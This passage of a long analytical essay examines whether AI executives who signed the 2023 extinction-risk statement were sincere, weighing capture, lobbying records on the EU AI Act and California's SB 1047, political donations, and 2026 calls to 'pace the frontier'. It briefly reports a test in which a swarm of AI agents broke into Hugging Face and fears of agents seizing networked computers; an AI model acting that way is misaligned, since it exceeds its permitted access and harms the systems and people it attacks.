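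The extinction statement doesn't mention any rule, so evidence about why executives signed has to come from what they asked for elsewhere. Altman told lawmakers in May 2023 that he did not want to slow down smaller start-ups or open-source projects, then added, "We still need them to comply with things" (Fortune, 2023). By July 2026, he, Hassabis and Amodei had each published a proposal for outside testing of the most powerful models (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Amodei wanted a federal agency able to block a release, modeled on the aviation regulator. Hassabis preferred an industry-funded body under federal oversight, like the one that regulates American stockbrokers, and Altman preferred an American-led international forum like the nuclear inspectorate. Axios pointed out that their companies already employed the lawyers and security teams needed to get through a complicated certification,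 while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

That is roughly what the capture theory predicts. However, all three proposals were aimed at a small class of very powerful models, which would spare most start-ups. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that in the same month Google and OpenAI also signed a letter, organised by the chipmaker Nvidia, supporting models whose trained parameters anyone can download. Companies that wanted the law to eliminate such models would have had little reason to sign, although signing that letter required no more of them than signing the extinction statement. Their lobbying records are better evidence than either signature.

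Of the four motives, this has the clearest financial logic and is the easiest for an executive to hold alongside real fear of AI. An executive who believes that AI is dangerous and that their own company is unusually careful will favour strict rules for everybody and expect to do well under them.

### Drawing attention away from present harms

Whittaker also told Wong that people were using a "ghost story" to hijack attention from the problems that regulation ought to solve. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, listed some of those problems in Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*: whether people had consented to the use of their data, whether the systems were legal, and how much false information they produced.

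Calo argued that a company might prefer the public to worry about extinction because correcting biased or error-prone systems takes staff and money, and shareholders don't like spending either. He guessed that "mitigating the risk of extinction" would amount to some vague white papers, workshops led by philosophers, and donations to sympathetic computer science laboratories, all cheap by comparison. Wong argued in the Atlantic that the audience mattered as well, because present harms fall mainly on marginalised people and are easier for others to ignore, whereas the end of civilisation would hurt the privileged too. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic bias, told Wong that people listen when Altman speaks, however far his words are from how the harms actually occur.

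If this theory is right, the executives would welcome discussion of remote dangers and resist rules about current ones. Altman's statements in May 2023 fit this pattern. Days after asking the US Senate for regulation, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the European Union if the EU's AI law proved too strict. The draft law would have required companies to publish summaries of the copyrighted material they trained on. After a backlash, he said OpenAI had no plans to leave.

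The historian Émile Torres predicted that these executives would never sign a similar document about harms their companies were already causing. Anyone could test this by drafting one and sending it to them. A refusal would support the theory but not prove it, because signing would amount to admitting fault, and company lawyers would object whatever the executives felt about extinction.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had anticipated the objection. In its launch press release, it described addressing the harm people were already suffering as "crucial", and Hendrycks spoke of tackling immediate and future risks together. Hassabis also began his list of risks with misinformation and bias. Calo responded that money and attention are finite in practice, and that the word "priority" in the statement implies this.

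He may be right about the effect but wrong about the executives' motive. The executives did not choose the subject. Krueger proposed a sentence about extinction and CAIS drafted it, both for reasons unrelated to OpenAI's copyright problems, and the executives could only sign or decline. A company trying to divert regulators' attention would also be taking a risk by announcing that its whole field might be lethal.

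Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that other risks from AI are as important as extinction and far more urgent, and that people misusing AI would do serious damage long before any system went rogue. If they are right, the statement has its priorities wrong, whatever the signatories' motives.

### A reputation for responsibility at no cost

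Albert Fox Cahn, who ran a campaign group against mass surveillance, saw the calls for regulation as a "really savvy attempt to avoid getting lumped in with tech platforms like Facebook". Politicians had spent years attacking social media companies for ignoring the harm they did. An AI executive who is the first to raise the alarm looks different, and can later say the company begged for regulation. Wong recalled two earlier executives who had asked for rules. Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in 2018 that he would welcome "the right regulation". Sam Bankman-Fried asked for clear guidelines on cryptocurrency in early 2022, and police arrested him for fraud by the end of that year.

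Hardly anyone at the leading laboratories signed the 2023 letter demanding a six-month pause, but many signed the extinction-risk statement, which made no specific demand and so committed them to little. This pattern can't distinguish executives who wanted only the reputational benefit from sincere ones who thought the pause unworkable, because both would have signed the statement and not the letter.

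Wong compared the executives' posture to the crisis communications of tobacco and oil companies, but those industries are better known for denial. Two years before the statement, in *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) cited tobacco companies' assurances to the public that cigarettes were safe. He thought that salaries, stock options and reputations would make it very hard for people in AI to accept that their product might be dangerous. In his account, this conflict of interest explained why so many of them dismissed the risk.

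Executives' conflict of interest had been used to explain why they played down the risk of extinction from AI, and within two years critics were using it to explain why executives proclaimed that risk. Both explanations may be true of different people, since someone with a secure lead in a market gains more from regulation than someone trying to enter it. But because the conflict can explain alarm and reassurance equally well, it is not much use for predicting either. Critics have to show why a particular executive, given their market position, would gain more from raising the alarm than from offering reassurance.

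### Whether signing was a statement against interest

Defenders argue that the executives who signed were sincere. People who say something damaging to themselves usually believe it, and an executive who calls the company's technology a threat to humanity seems to be saying something damaging. American courts use similar reasoning when they admit certain second-hand statements as evidence. The statement must have been so harmful to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

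The argument works only if signing had a downside that the executives could foresee and that outweighed any benefit. The warning could have brought regulation or frightened customers. Newport suggests that companies that publish reports on the dangers of their products may regret it when they are sued.

The extinction statement would give a plaintiff very little, though, because it doesn't name a company or product or quantify the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a signatory who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless people make a desperate effort to prevent it, told Sullivan in *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?* that the sentence sounds equally true to somebody who thinks the problem is more or less under control. He called it "a tent large enough to include me". A sentence that both Yudkowsky and a fairly relaxed executive can sign doesn't commit the executive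 to much. Altman had also told the Senate two weeks earlier that increasingly powerful models would need government intervention, so his signature added little to what a hostile lawyer or nervous customer could already quote.

Other people have given up far more to say similar things, so theirs are statements against interest in the ordinary sense. Hinton left Google. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions, because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives".

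A researcher whose chief executive had already signed risked almost nothing by signing too. Meta's leaders had not signed, so the signatures of the two Meta employees are probably better evidence of their beliefs than Altman's is of his.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander calls the theories about the executives' motives "clearly false". He argues that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, that experts without company ties are just as worried, and that such plots "would be incredibly dumb".

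There are good reasons to think the executives who signed were sincere. A company that wants to seem powerful can publish test results, and one that wants licensing can talk about hackers or national security. Telling the public that the technology may exterminate them invites a ban and gives a slogan to people who want the company closed. If the executives were pretending, rival firms would also have to keep up the same pretence for years without a single defector releasing a memo that exposed it.

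Even so, the argument is strongest against the claim of a deliberate plot, and most critics alleged something looser. An executive could have signed out of mild worry, while noticing that signing would also please politicians and interest investors. Companies also sometimes misjudge such plans, and this one would have looked less foolish in May 2023, when the executives were on good terms with the senators and the likely consequence was a few hearings.

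### "Why are you still building it?"

Bender told Wong that even if the executives meant what they signed, one had to ask why people who thought the technology so dangerous were "still building it". Lazar and two colleagues argued that if industry leaders believe existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything to governments. If the leaders think the danger is further off, as the three critics suspected most signatories did, more urgent risks should come first.

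Newport argues that the companies either believe their warnings, in which case any response except stopping work and lobbying others to stop would be "monstrous", or don't believe them and are frightening millions of people for money, which would be just as bad.

Executives who believe that the risk is real but small can sign the statement and keep working on AI without contradiction, especially if they also expect AI to cure diseases. Lila Ibrahim, a Google DeepMind executive who signed, was asked three years later how likely extinction was. She replied, "It's not zero," and said that anything more precise would be a guess. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, also quotes her as saying that it would "be irresponsible of us not to talk about existential risk". She did not forecast doom, though readers who took the statement that way may feel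 misled.

Executives who think the risk is large usually defend continuing by arguing that stopping alone would not help. Newport describes a 2026 report in which Anthropic favoured slowing down "if it were possible" and implied that it would carry on for as long as less cautious developers did. Alexander (2026) defends a version of this argument in *Against SURA*, where he argues against the policy "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". He would prefer a global pause. If the world fails to agree on one, he wants the companies most concerned about safety to keep developing AI and get as far ahead as possible, so that they can stop just short of superintelligence and use their lead to make it safe before a less careful rival catches up.

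Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied to Alexander in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this plan was functionally the same as the cruder one of winning the race because we are the good guys. In both cases a company decides that powerful AI is dangerous and therefore builds it faster. Newport replies that you are not entitled to do a bad thing just because somebody else might do it. He points to the biotechnology industry, which responded to worries about genetic engineering in the 1990s by lobbying for limits on the worst uses.

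These are strong moral objections, but they don't show that the executives were insincere. People who believe they are in a race often keep competing, and a person can believe in a danger and respond to it badly. The objections do show where the conflict of interest is likely to do most damage. An executive gets no obvious reward for concluding that AI is dangerous, but concluding that the world will be safer if their own company builds it first is worth billions of dollars to them. Signatories of the extinction statement didn't have to defend that second judgement, and it is the one on which outsiders have most reason to want a disinterested opinion.

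### How much a signature reveals

Bayes' rule shows how far a signature should change a reader's mind. Let H be the claim that a particular signatory privately judges the risk serious, and suppose a sceptical reader starts by giving H odds of 1:4 (a probability of 20%). The reader then multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that the person would sign if H is true divided by the chance that they would sign if it is false. The figures that follow are invented for illustration.

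An executive with several business reasons to sign might have a 0.6 chance of signing if worried and a 0.5 chance if not. The ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2, so a signature moves the odds that the executive is worried from 1:4 to 1.2:4, or from 20% to 23%. The reader learns almost nothing from the signature, because the executive was nearly as likely to sign without being worried.

If signing would anger an employer or put a job at risk, perhaps only 30% of worried people would sign, and 5% of the others. The ratio is 6, so the odds become 6:4 and the probability of H rises to 60%. Worried people are half as likely to sign as they are when signing carries little risk, but a signature is much stronger evidence because so few unworried people would sign.

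Each alleged motive gives an unworried executive one more reason to sign, which raises the 0.5 probability that such an executive would sign. If the critics are right about all of the motives, that probability might reach 0.6. The ratio would then be 1, so the signature would be no evidence of what the executive believes, and the reader should stay at 20%. For the signature to be evidence of disbelief and push the reader below 20%, the critics would have to show that unworried executives were more likely to sign than worried ones, which nobody has argued.

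A reader's starting odds affect the conclusion much more than a signature that was easy to give. A reader who already put H at 60%, perhaps because the executive had been giving the same warning for years, would end at 64%.

Executives who signed because they believed the statement could still be wrong. Karpf (2026), a critic of the companies, accepts in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that the insiders who predict catastrophe mean it and aren't just marketing, but he sees no reason to agree with them. In his view, nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalists, a movement that grew up around online writing about how to reason well, and they have absorbed the idea from one another. Their belief is evidence of danger only if there is some reason to think they would be less worried if the danger were smaller. Their knowledge of unreleased systems might be such a reason.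 If Karpf is right about where the belief came from, their worry is less likely to reflect the actual danger.

Several signatures are stronger evidence than one only if the executives decided at least partly independently. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% probability that the heads of AI companies as a group judge the risk serious. Five independent signatures, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would multiply the odds by about 2.5 and raise the probability to 38%. But if one chief executive signed and the other four followed because their absence would have looked bad, the five signatures would provide only as much evidence as one, and the probability would rise only to 23%. The real case was probably somewhere in between. CAIS collected the signatures through a network of people who knew each other, and the executives were watching their rivals closely.

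### The interests of critics and non-signers

Meta, whose leaders did not sign, was one of the largest companies giving its models away, so it stood to lose more than its rivals from rules against open release. Like a signature that was easy to give, a missing one is weak evidence of what an executive believed. If a Meta executive who judged the risk serious had a 70% chance of not signing, out of loyalty to the company's position, and one who did not had a 95% chance, a missing signature lowers the probability that the executive judged the risk serious only from 20% to 16%. The drop would be even smaller if CAIS might not have asked the executive to sign.

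LeCun worked for Meta when he accused three of its competitors of regulatory capture, so by Thompson's definition he had the same kind of conflict of interest as they did. He has held that position since. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* describes him repeating the charge while he was reportedly preparing to leave Meta. By October 2026 he was running an AI company that Alexander valued at $3 billion. His consistency is some evidence that Meta's interests did not produce his views, just as Amodei's long record of warnings is some evidence that business interests did not produce Amodei's. However, strict regulation would presumably be bad for LeCun's new company too.

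Ng has business interests in AI too. SiliconANGLE (2023) lists him as a co-founder of the education companies DeepLearning.AI and Coursera and a former chief scientist of the AI group at Baidu, the Chinese search company. A business that teaches people to build AI has more potential students if building it doesn't require a licence. Ng criticised the scientists less harshly than the companies. In *Existential Risk?*, a letter he published a week after the statement, he said he respected some of the signatories and did not understand their fear.

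Andreessen's conflict is the easiest to describe. His firm owns stakes in start-ups, which would bear the compliance costs he warned about. Bootleggers can oppose a law as well as support it, and he would be a natural candidate. So would Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who organised the 2026 letter in favour of open models. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who trains or runs them.

Critics outside the large companies usually have milder conflicts. Luccioni worked at Hugging Face, which hosts open models for other developers. Bender, Raji and Whittaker had built their reputations on work about the harms of existing systems, and if Calo is right that attention and money are finite, they lose some of both when the public worries about extinction. Alexander belongs to the AI safety community whose good faith he is defending. The New York Times was suing OpenAI over copyright when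 it published Newport's attack on OpenAI and Anthropic, and it disclosed the lawsuit in a note in the middle of the essay.

These interests don't refute an argument that readers can check for themselves. Anyone can estimate whether a start-up could afford a proposed licensing scheme, and LeCun's job doesn't affect the answer. But LeCun also wrote in 2023 that he knew it was possible to produce AI systems that are "safe and under our control". Most readers would have to take his word for that, and they have as much reason to discount it as they do an executive's warning.

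## What the companies and their leaders did before and after signing

The motives critics alleged can be checked against what the companies and their leaders did. Executives who made up the danger to sell a product would have had no reason to mention it before they had one. If they wanted strict rules to keep out rivals, they would have backed strict bills, and if they only wanted to look responsible, they would have called for regulation in general but opposed specific bills. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have behaved differently enough that a finding about one doesn't apply to the others.

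### Warnings from before there was much to sell

Altman was warning about AI before OpenAI was founded. In February 2015, when he ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, he wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everybody. He argued that a machine would not have to hate people to wipe them out. It might do so while pursuing an unrelated goal, much as we kill bacteria when we wash our hands without wishing them harm. He also recalled that when he worked in Stanford's AI laboratory, programs often reached their goals in ways nobody had predicted.

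That June, Altman told a conference that AI would most likely destroy the world, but that people would build some "great companies" first. According to Galef's *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (2015), he added that if he were president he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such research. He was evidently thinking about both the dangers of AI and its commercial potential before he had an AI company of his own.

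These statements are strong evidence against the idea that Altman invented the danger to sell ChatGPT, which OpenAI released more than seven years later. They are weaker evidence against the charge that he stood to benefit from public worry about unsafe AI, which could help him attract donors and researchers to a safety-minded laboratory. He co-founded OpenAI that December, and in its 2024 letter about a California bill, OpenAI (2024) still described its original goal as creating safe artificial general intelligence. The forum post *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence* reprints both parts of his essay. In the second part, he called for governments to regulate the technology, ideally in a way that slowed down the bad actors and sped up the good ones, presumably including himself. Still, a long argument on a personal blog, written before the company existed, seems an odd way to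 begin a sales campaign for it.

Amodei was also interested in the subject before he had a company, but his defenders have overstated what he said. Alexander writes that in 2013, before Amodei worked in technology, he was discussing the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity, and offers a 62-page transcript as proof. It records a meeting that October with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked on how to make a superhuman AI safe. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. MIRI's published summary of the disagreements (2014) names him in six of them, and he took the less worried side each time.

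One of the six concerned an AI that learns to make people happy by getting them to smile. Yudkowsky feared that once such a system became powerful enough, it would fill the universe with smiling faces instead of making anyone happy. In the transcript, which MIRI also published, Amodei replied that this AI would have "a very brittle model of the world". He suggested that many of the AIs capable of ending the world might make some disabling mistake before they became a threat. He also thought it would be fairly easy to get people to act on safety, and pointed out that NASA took the risk from asteroids seriously.

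The meeting is therefore good evidence that Amodei cared about the question when he had nothing to gain from it, but it is poor evidence that he was alarmed. He became more worried over the years in which he took a job in AI and then started a company. He also learned a great deal in those years about how the systems work, so the change could have come from knowledge, self-interest or both.

Better evidence dates from 2017, when Amodei was an employee at OpenAI, then still a nonprofit, and worked mainly on safety. Alexander quotes a podcast from that July in which Amodei hoped that the organisations building advanced AI could be made to cooperate, because he feared an arms race in which they would neglect safety. The same year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as an adviser on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed to OpenAI's executives that AI laboratories form a coalition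 and eventually work with an international body. In Hedley's account, which Alexander takes from the New Yorker, Greg Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Amodei published a very similar plan in 2026, shortly before selling shares in Anthropic to the public. The 2017 version makes it hard to believe that he came up with the plan to help sell the shares.

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Suleyman and also signed the extinction statement, discussed the risk publicly years before signing. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* dates his interview with the website Less Wrong to 2011, a year after DeepMind started and before Google bought it. Asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction soon after reaching human level, Legg answered that it might be 5% or 50%, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He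 ranked AI as the century's greatest risk, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He already had a company, but it was a small research start-up with hardly anything to advertise. He also worried that publicity could backfire, because companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

None of this rules out regulatory capture, since a sincere believer can want that too.

### What the heads of the largest firms said

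Most heads of the biggest technology companies played down the danger from AI, which suggests that talk of extinction is not good for technology companies in general. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired in June 2023, within weeks of the extinction statement, that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018 and said in 2023 that AI tools were much more likely to save us than to destroy us. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a New Yorker writer that AI was no different from how microwaves work.

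Others avoided the subject. When an interviewer asked Tim Cook of Apple about extinction in June 2023, he called for regulation but did not answer the question. Andy Jassy of Amazon praised the technology in his 2024 letter to shareholders and did not mention the risk. Sundar Pichai of Google went furthest of this group, telling 60 Minutes in April 2023 that humanity might one day lose control of the technology it was developing. Musk, the clear exception, had warned about extinction for about a decade.

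Mark Zuckerberg appears to have thought the warnings were bad for business. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he chose "more hysterical". In his book *Genius Makers*, the journalist Cade Metz describes a 2014 meeting to which Zuckerberg invited Musk, hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by pushing into AI.

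This record is strong evidence against a plot by the technology industry as a whole. The largest firms have the most lawyers and could comply with almost any rule, so they would likely benefit most from rules that hold back smaller rivals. Yet they mostly told the public not to worry.

This evidence is weaker for the specialised laboratories. Microsoft and Apple sell to customers who want a dependable product, and Nvidia sells more chips when more people build AI. But OpenAI and Anthropic had to raise billions of dollars from investors who needed to believe that AI would soon be enormously powerful, so a frightening forecast could have helped them more. A person's employer also doesn't determine whether they signed. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the extinction statement although Nadella did not, and Hassabis signed it while working for Pichai, who didn't.

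### OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels

In the weeks after asking the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful AI systems, Altman toured world capitals and called for global regulation. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, then published documents about OpenAI's dealings with EU officials. Time had obtained the documents through freedom of information requests.

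The draft AI Act imposed strict duties, including traceability and human oversight, on any system it classed as "high risk", and some legislators wanted that class to include general-purpose systems such as GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and said this worried them. In September the company sent a seven-page white paper arguing that GPT-3 was not itself high-risk, although people could put it to high-risk uses.

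The company also objected to an amendment that would have classed a system as high risk if it generated text or images that people might take for authentic human work. It wanted exceptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions, and permission to update its systems for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment. OpenAI got much of what it wanted. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk, and it gave the makers of large "foundation models" a shorter list of duties. Daniel Leufer, an analyst at the digital rights group Access Now, told Perrigo that OpenAI's message amounted to "trust us to self-regulate".

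OpenAI wrote the white paper two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman signed the extinction statement, so the paper doesn't show that the company was asking for rules in public while fighting them in private. OpenAI told Perrigo that policymakers had asked for its views and that the law had changed a lot since. But in May 2023 Altman still said he had many criticisms of the law, and he had briefly threatened to leave Europe, so the company's position had probably not changed much.

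The episode counts against Andreessen and LeCun's theory, because a company that wanted heavy regulation as a barrier to rivals would have welcomed the high-risk label. It fits Whittaker's expectation that the companies would try to weaken rules. Microsoft and Google had lobbied similarly, arguing that the duties should fall on whoever applies a general system to a risky purpose. The firms applying these systems are often smaller than the ones building them, so such a rule could also have burdened smaller companies, but it would not have stopped anyone from building a rival model.

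The white paper also lends some support to Calo's suspicion, because the uses OpenAI tried to protect, in hiring and in schools, could hurt people now. Yet someone who sincerely feared superintelligence could have written the same document. GPT-3 was not going to cause human extinction, and such a person might well regard rules about exam questions as a distraction. The documents prove that OpenAI resisted rules about present harms, but not that its chief executive talked about extinction in order to help it resist.

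### The California bill

SB 1047, the California bill that CAIS's lobbying arm co-sponsored, is a better test because it dealt with catastrophes. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and to take "reasonable care" to keep it from causing a catastrophe. They would also have had to give the state's attorney general a statement of compliance and could have faced lawsuits and fines, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*. The duties applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Ten-person start-ups were not going to train one, so the bill would have done little to keep them out of the market, though it could have affected companies such as Meta that release very large open models.

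OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill. In a letter to Senator Wiener on 21 August 2024, the company supported federal regulation instead, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that a state law could slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

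OpenAI's preference for federal law is reasonable in itself, since fifty different state laws could be a nuisance and Altman had asked Congress, not California, for a licensing agency. But Congress had no comparable bill close to passing, so in practice OpenAI was choosing between the California bill and no law. Its conduct counts against the theory that it wanted strict rules to shut out competitors, but fits the charge that its leaders wanted credit for requesting regulation without having to obey any.

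Anthropic first sent a letter offering to support the bill if the legislature amended it. In a second letter, sent to Governor Newsom and dated the same day as OpenAI's, Anthropic (2024) judged that the new version's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though the company was "not certain of this". It described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and its own proposal. Legislators had adopted many of its amendments and rejected many others.

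Both sides of the argument can cite Anthropic's cautious support for the bill, which it had helped to soften. A company that cared only about its reputation could have stayed out of the debate or joined its competitors in opposing the bill. However, Anthropic already had a safety framework of the kind the bill would have required. In its earlier letter, it called such frameworks "a reasonable burden" for companies with the resources to train a covered model. The law would have made less careful rivals pay for something Anthropic was already paying for, which Anthropic could have wanted out of sincere concern for safety or for competitive advantage.

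Google and Meta both sent Wiener letters raising concerns, and Meta warned that the bill could make California unfavourable to AI development, as ThePrint reported. Meta's objection matched what its leaders had said all along. Google's is harder to interpret because Hassabis, who runs a subsidiary, had signed the extinction statement but Google had not, and he doesn't necessarily decide what the parent company tells a state senator. Newsom vetoed the bill, so no one could see how the companies would have behaved under it.

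### Softer words and political money

Altman's public tone had changed by then. In an interview just before OpenAI's board briefly removed him in November 2023, he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct, and that "it's going to be great". His September 2024 essay, "The Intelligence Age", did not mention extinction and named only one drawback, a significant change in the labour market. Amodei's tone shifted less. His October 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace", described how well things could go, partly to answer his reputation as a pessimist.

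Altman dropped his warnings in years when OpenAI was raising more money and selling to more businesses than ever before. This counts against the theory that the warnings were advertising, since they should have been most valuable then. He may still have used fear cynically while OpenAI needed attention and recruits, then dropped it once investors and customers preferred reassurance. Or he may have been sincere and become less worried after watching ChatGPT mostly do what people asked. Either way, by late 2024 his signature was a poor guide to what he was telling the public.

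According to Axios, Amodei returned to the risks of AI in a 38-page essay published in January 2026. He warned of "real danger" that superhuman intelligence would cause civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly.

Companies and their leaders also began spending on opposite sides of American elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, were among the backers who launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns if it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. Leading the Future favours light national rules over state laws, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored an AI safety bill in New York's legislature. Meta set up its own super PACs that year. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports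 candidates who want stronger safeguards.

A donation is better evidence of a company's motives than a signature because the company has to give up money. Anthropic's gift counts against the idea that it wanted to look responsible without spending anything. But the gift doesn't show whether Anthropic believed in the risk or hoped for favourable rules, since either motive would lead a company to fund candidates who support regulation.

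Brockman and his wife gave their own money, so it would be unfair to attribute the donation to OpenAI, let alone to Altman. Still, Brockman was president of a company that had asked Congress for regulation, and he was helping to pay for campaigns against politicians who wrote AI regulation. Andreessen's donation was consistent with everything he had said since 2023. If the largest laboratories had wanted regulation to keep out competitors, as Andreessen claimed, it is odd that OpenAI's president joined him in paying to prevent it.

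### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei asked the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. By "pacing" he meant that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm that they had.

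His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, regardless of what other companies did.

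The step Anthropic took by itself carried a real but fairly small risk, since evaluators with that much access can embarrass a company and may learn things it would prefer to keep secret. The larger sacrifice, slower progress, depended on everyone else slowing down too. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That was a sensible promise to make to people whose agreement he needed, but it also means that the plan was not a statement against interest in the way a unilateral slowdown would have been.

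Karpf (2026) made the sharpest objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares on the basis of a market it estimated at $30 trillion. Karpf was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, but asked why the industry should police itself. A slowdown agreed among competitors tends to preserve their ranking, which benefits the leader.

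Amodei now says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Anthropic was then behind OpenAI, and a halt to training anything stronger than GPT-4 would have given it time to catch up, so commercial interest alone might have led Amodei to favour a pause. But Anthropic also had to persuade investors that it could build much stronger models, and a pause would not have helped with that.

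Altman agreed with Amodei the same weekend. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a post in which he promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access. He wrote elsewhere that pacing did not mean stopping, but that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (ABC7 Los Angeles, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). His reasons may have differed from Amodei's. OpenAI had been losing ground to Anthropic, and a company that is behind gains when the leader slows down. It also had a reputation to repair after the Hugging Face break-in. A spokesperson said OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models, which is the largest sacrifice either company reported making, although its size depends on how long the pause lasted.

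Both chief executives took their warnings to the United Nations that month, and Altman attended a Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September. Four days later the Associated Press published *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), which examined what the companies had to gain. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told its reporter, Garance Burke, that they thought the companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. The midterm elections were approaching, as were stock market listings for which the companies needed investors. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. Its letters on SB 1047 support this claim, though they included reservations.

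Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told Burke that people were again talking about existential risk while neglecting dangers that exist today, such as the use of AI to kill people in war. Subjects the companies might prefer to avoid include data centres' effects on the environment, mass surveillance and hacking by AI agents.

Hacking doesn't belong on that list, at least in Amodei's case. He built his argument on the Hugging Face break-in, and although that incident was a competitor's, he acknowledged that similar, less severe ones had happened at Anthropic. Shoker's point about weapons is stronger, because neither chief executive's proposal for pacing would do much about military uses of the models their companies already had.

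The Trump administration's allies were hostile for another reason. David Sacks, a San Francisco venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, dismissed the calls for a slowdown as fearmongering by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Trump called the talk of risks to humanity a hoax designed to help China. Venture capitalists also stand to gain if AI grows quickly, so Sacks's accusation deserves the same scrutiny as the warnings.

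Their hostility also bears on the motive he alleged, because regulatory capture requires a government willing to regulate, and the administration had just ridiculed the idea. The companies may have had the next Congress in mind, but in the short term they were annoying an administration that could restrict their products, as Anthropic already knew from its trouble with export controls. Curbing China's AI development, a part of Amodei's programme to which Beijing objected, was easier to reconcile with Washington's wishes and with commercial interest.

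### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI business that Musk had merged into his rocket company. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported.

The suit describes a way to profit from warnings, one that critics had hardly discussed in 2023. Companies that race each other have to spend heavily on computing power and keep improving what they sell. If they all agree to slow down, each can spend less and charge customers more for longer. Economists would call this a cartel restricting output, and it would work without any regulator. A sincere belief in the danger would not be a complete defence, since American law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade even when they think it benefits the public.

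The subscribers would still have to prove that there was an agreement. Executives who praise one another's essays may just have the same opinion, and courts require more than parallel behaviour before they infer a conspiracy. Amodei had also raised the legal problem himself, writing that some kinds of coordination would need government support and asking for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety. That request makes a secret agreement to fix the market seem less likely. Altman was less cautious and said that companies should begin coordinating on safety without waiting for the government to legislate.

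The suit also shows that warnings had become riskier to give. Nobody could have built an antitrust case on a sentence about global priorities, but plaintiffs were able to quote a specific proposal to slow down within a week of its publication. Courts give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's own interest, and by that reasoning Amodei's essay is better evidence of his beliefs than his signature was. How much better depends on whether he foresaw the lawsuit, and his request for an exemption suggests that he foresaw at least the possibility.

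### Anthropic's listing and the law on stating risks

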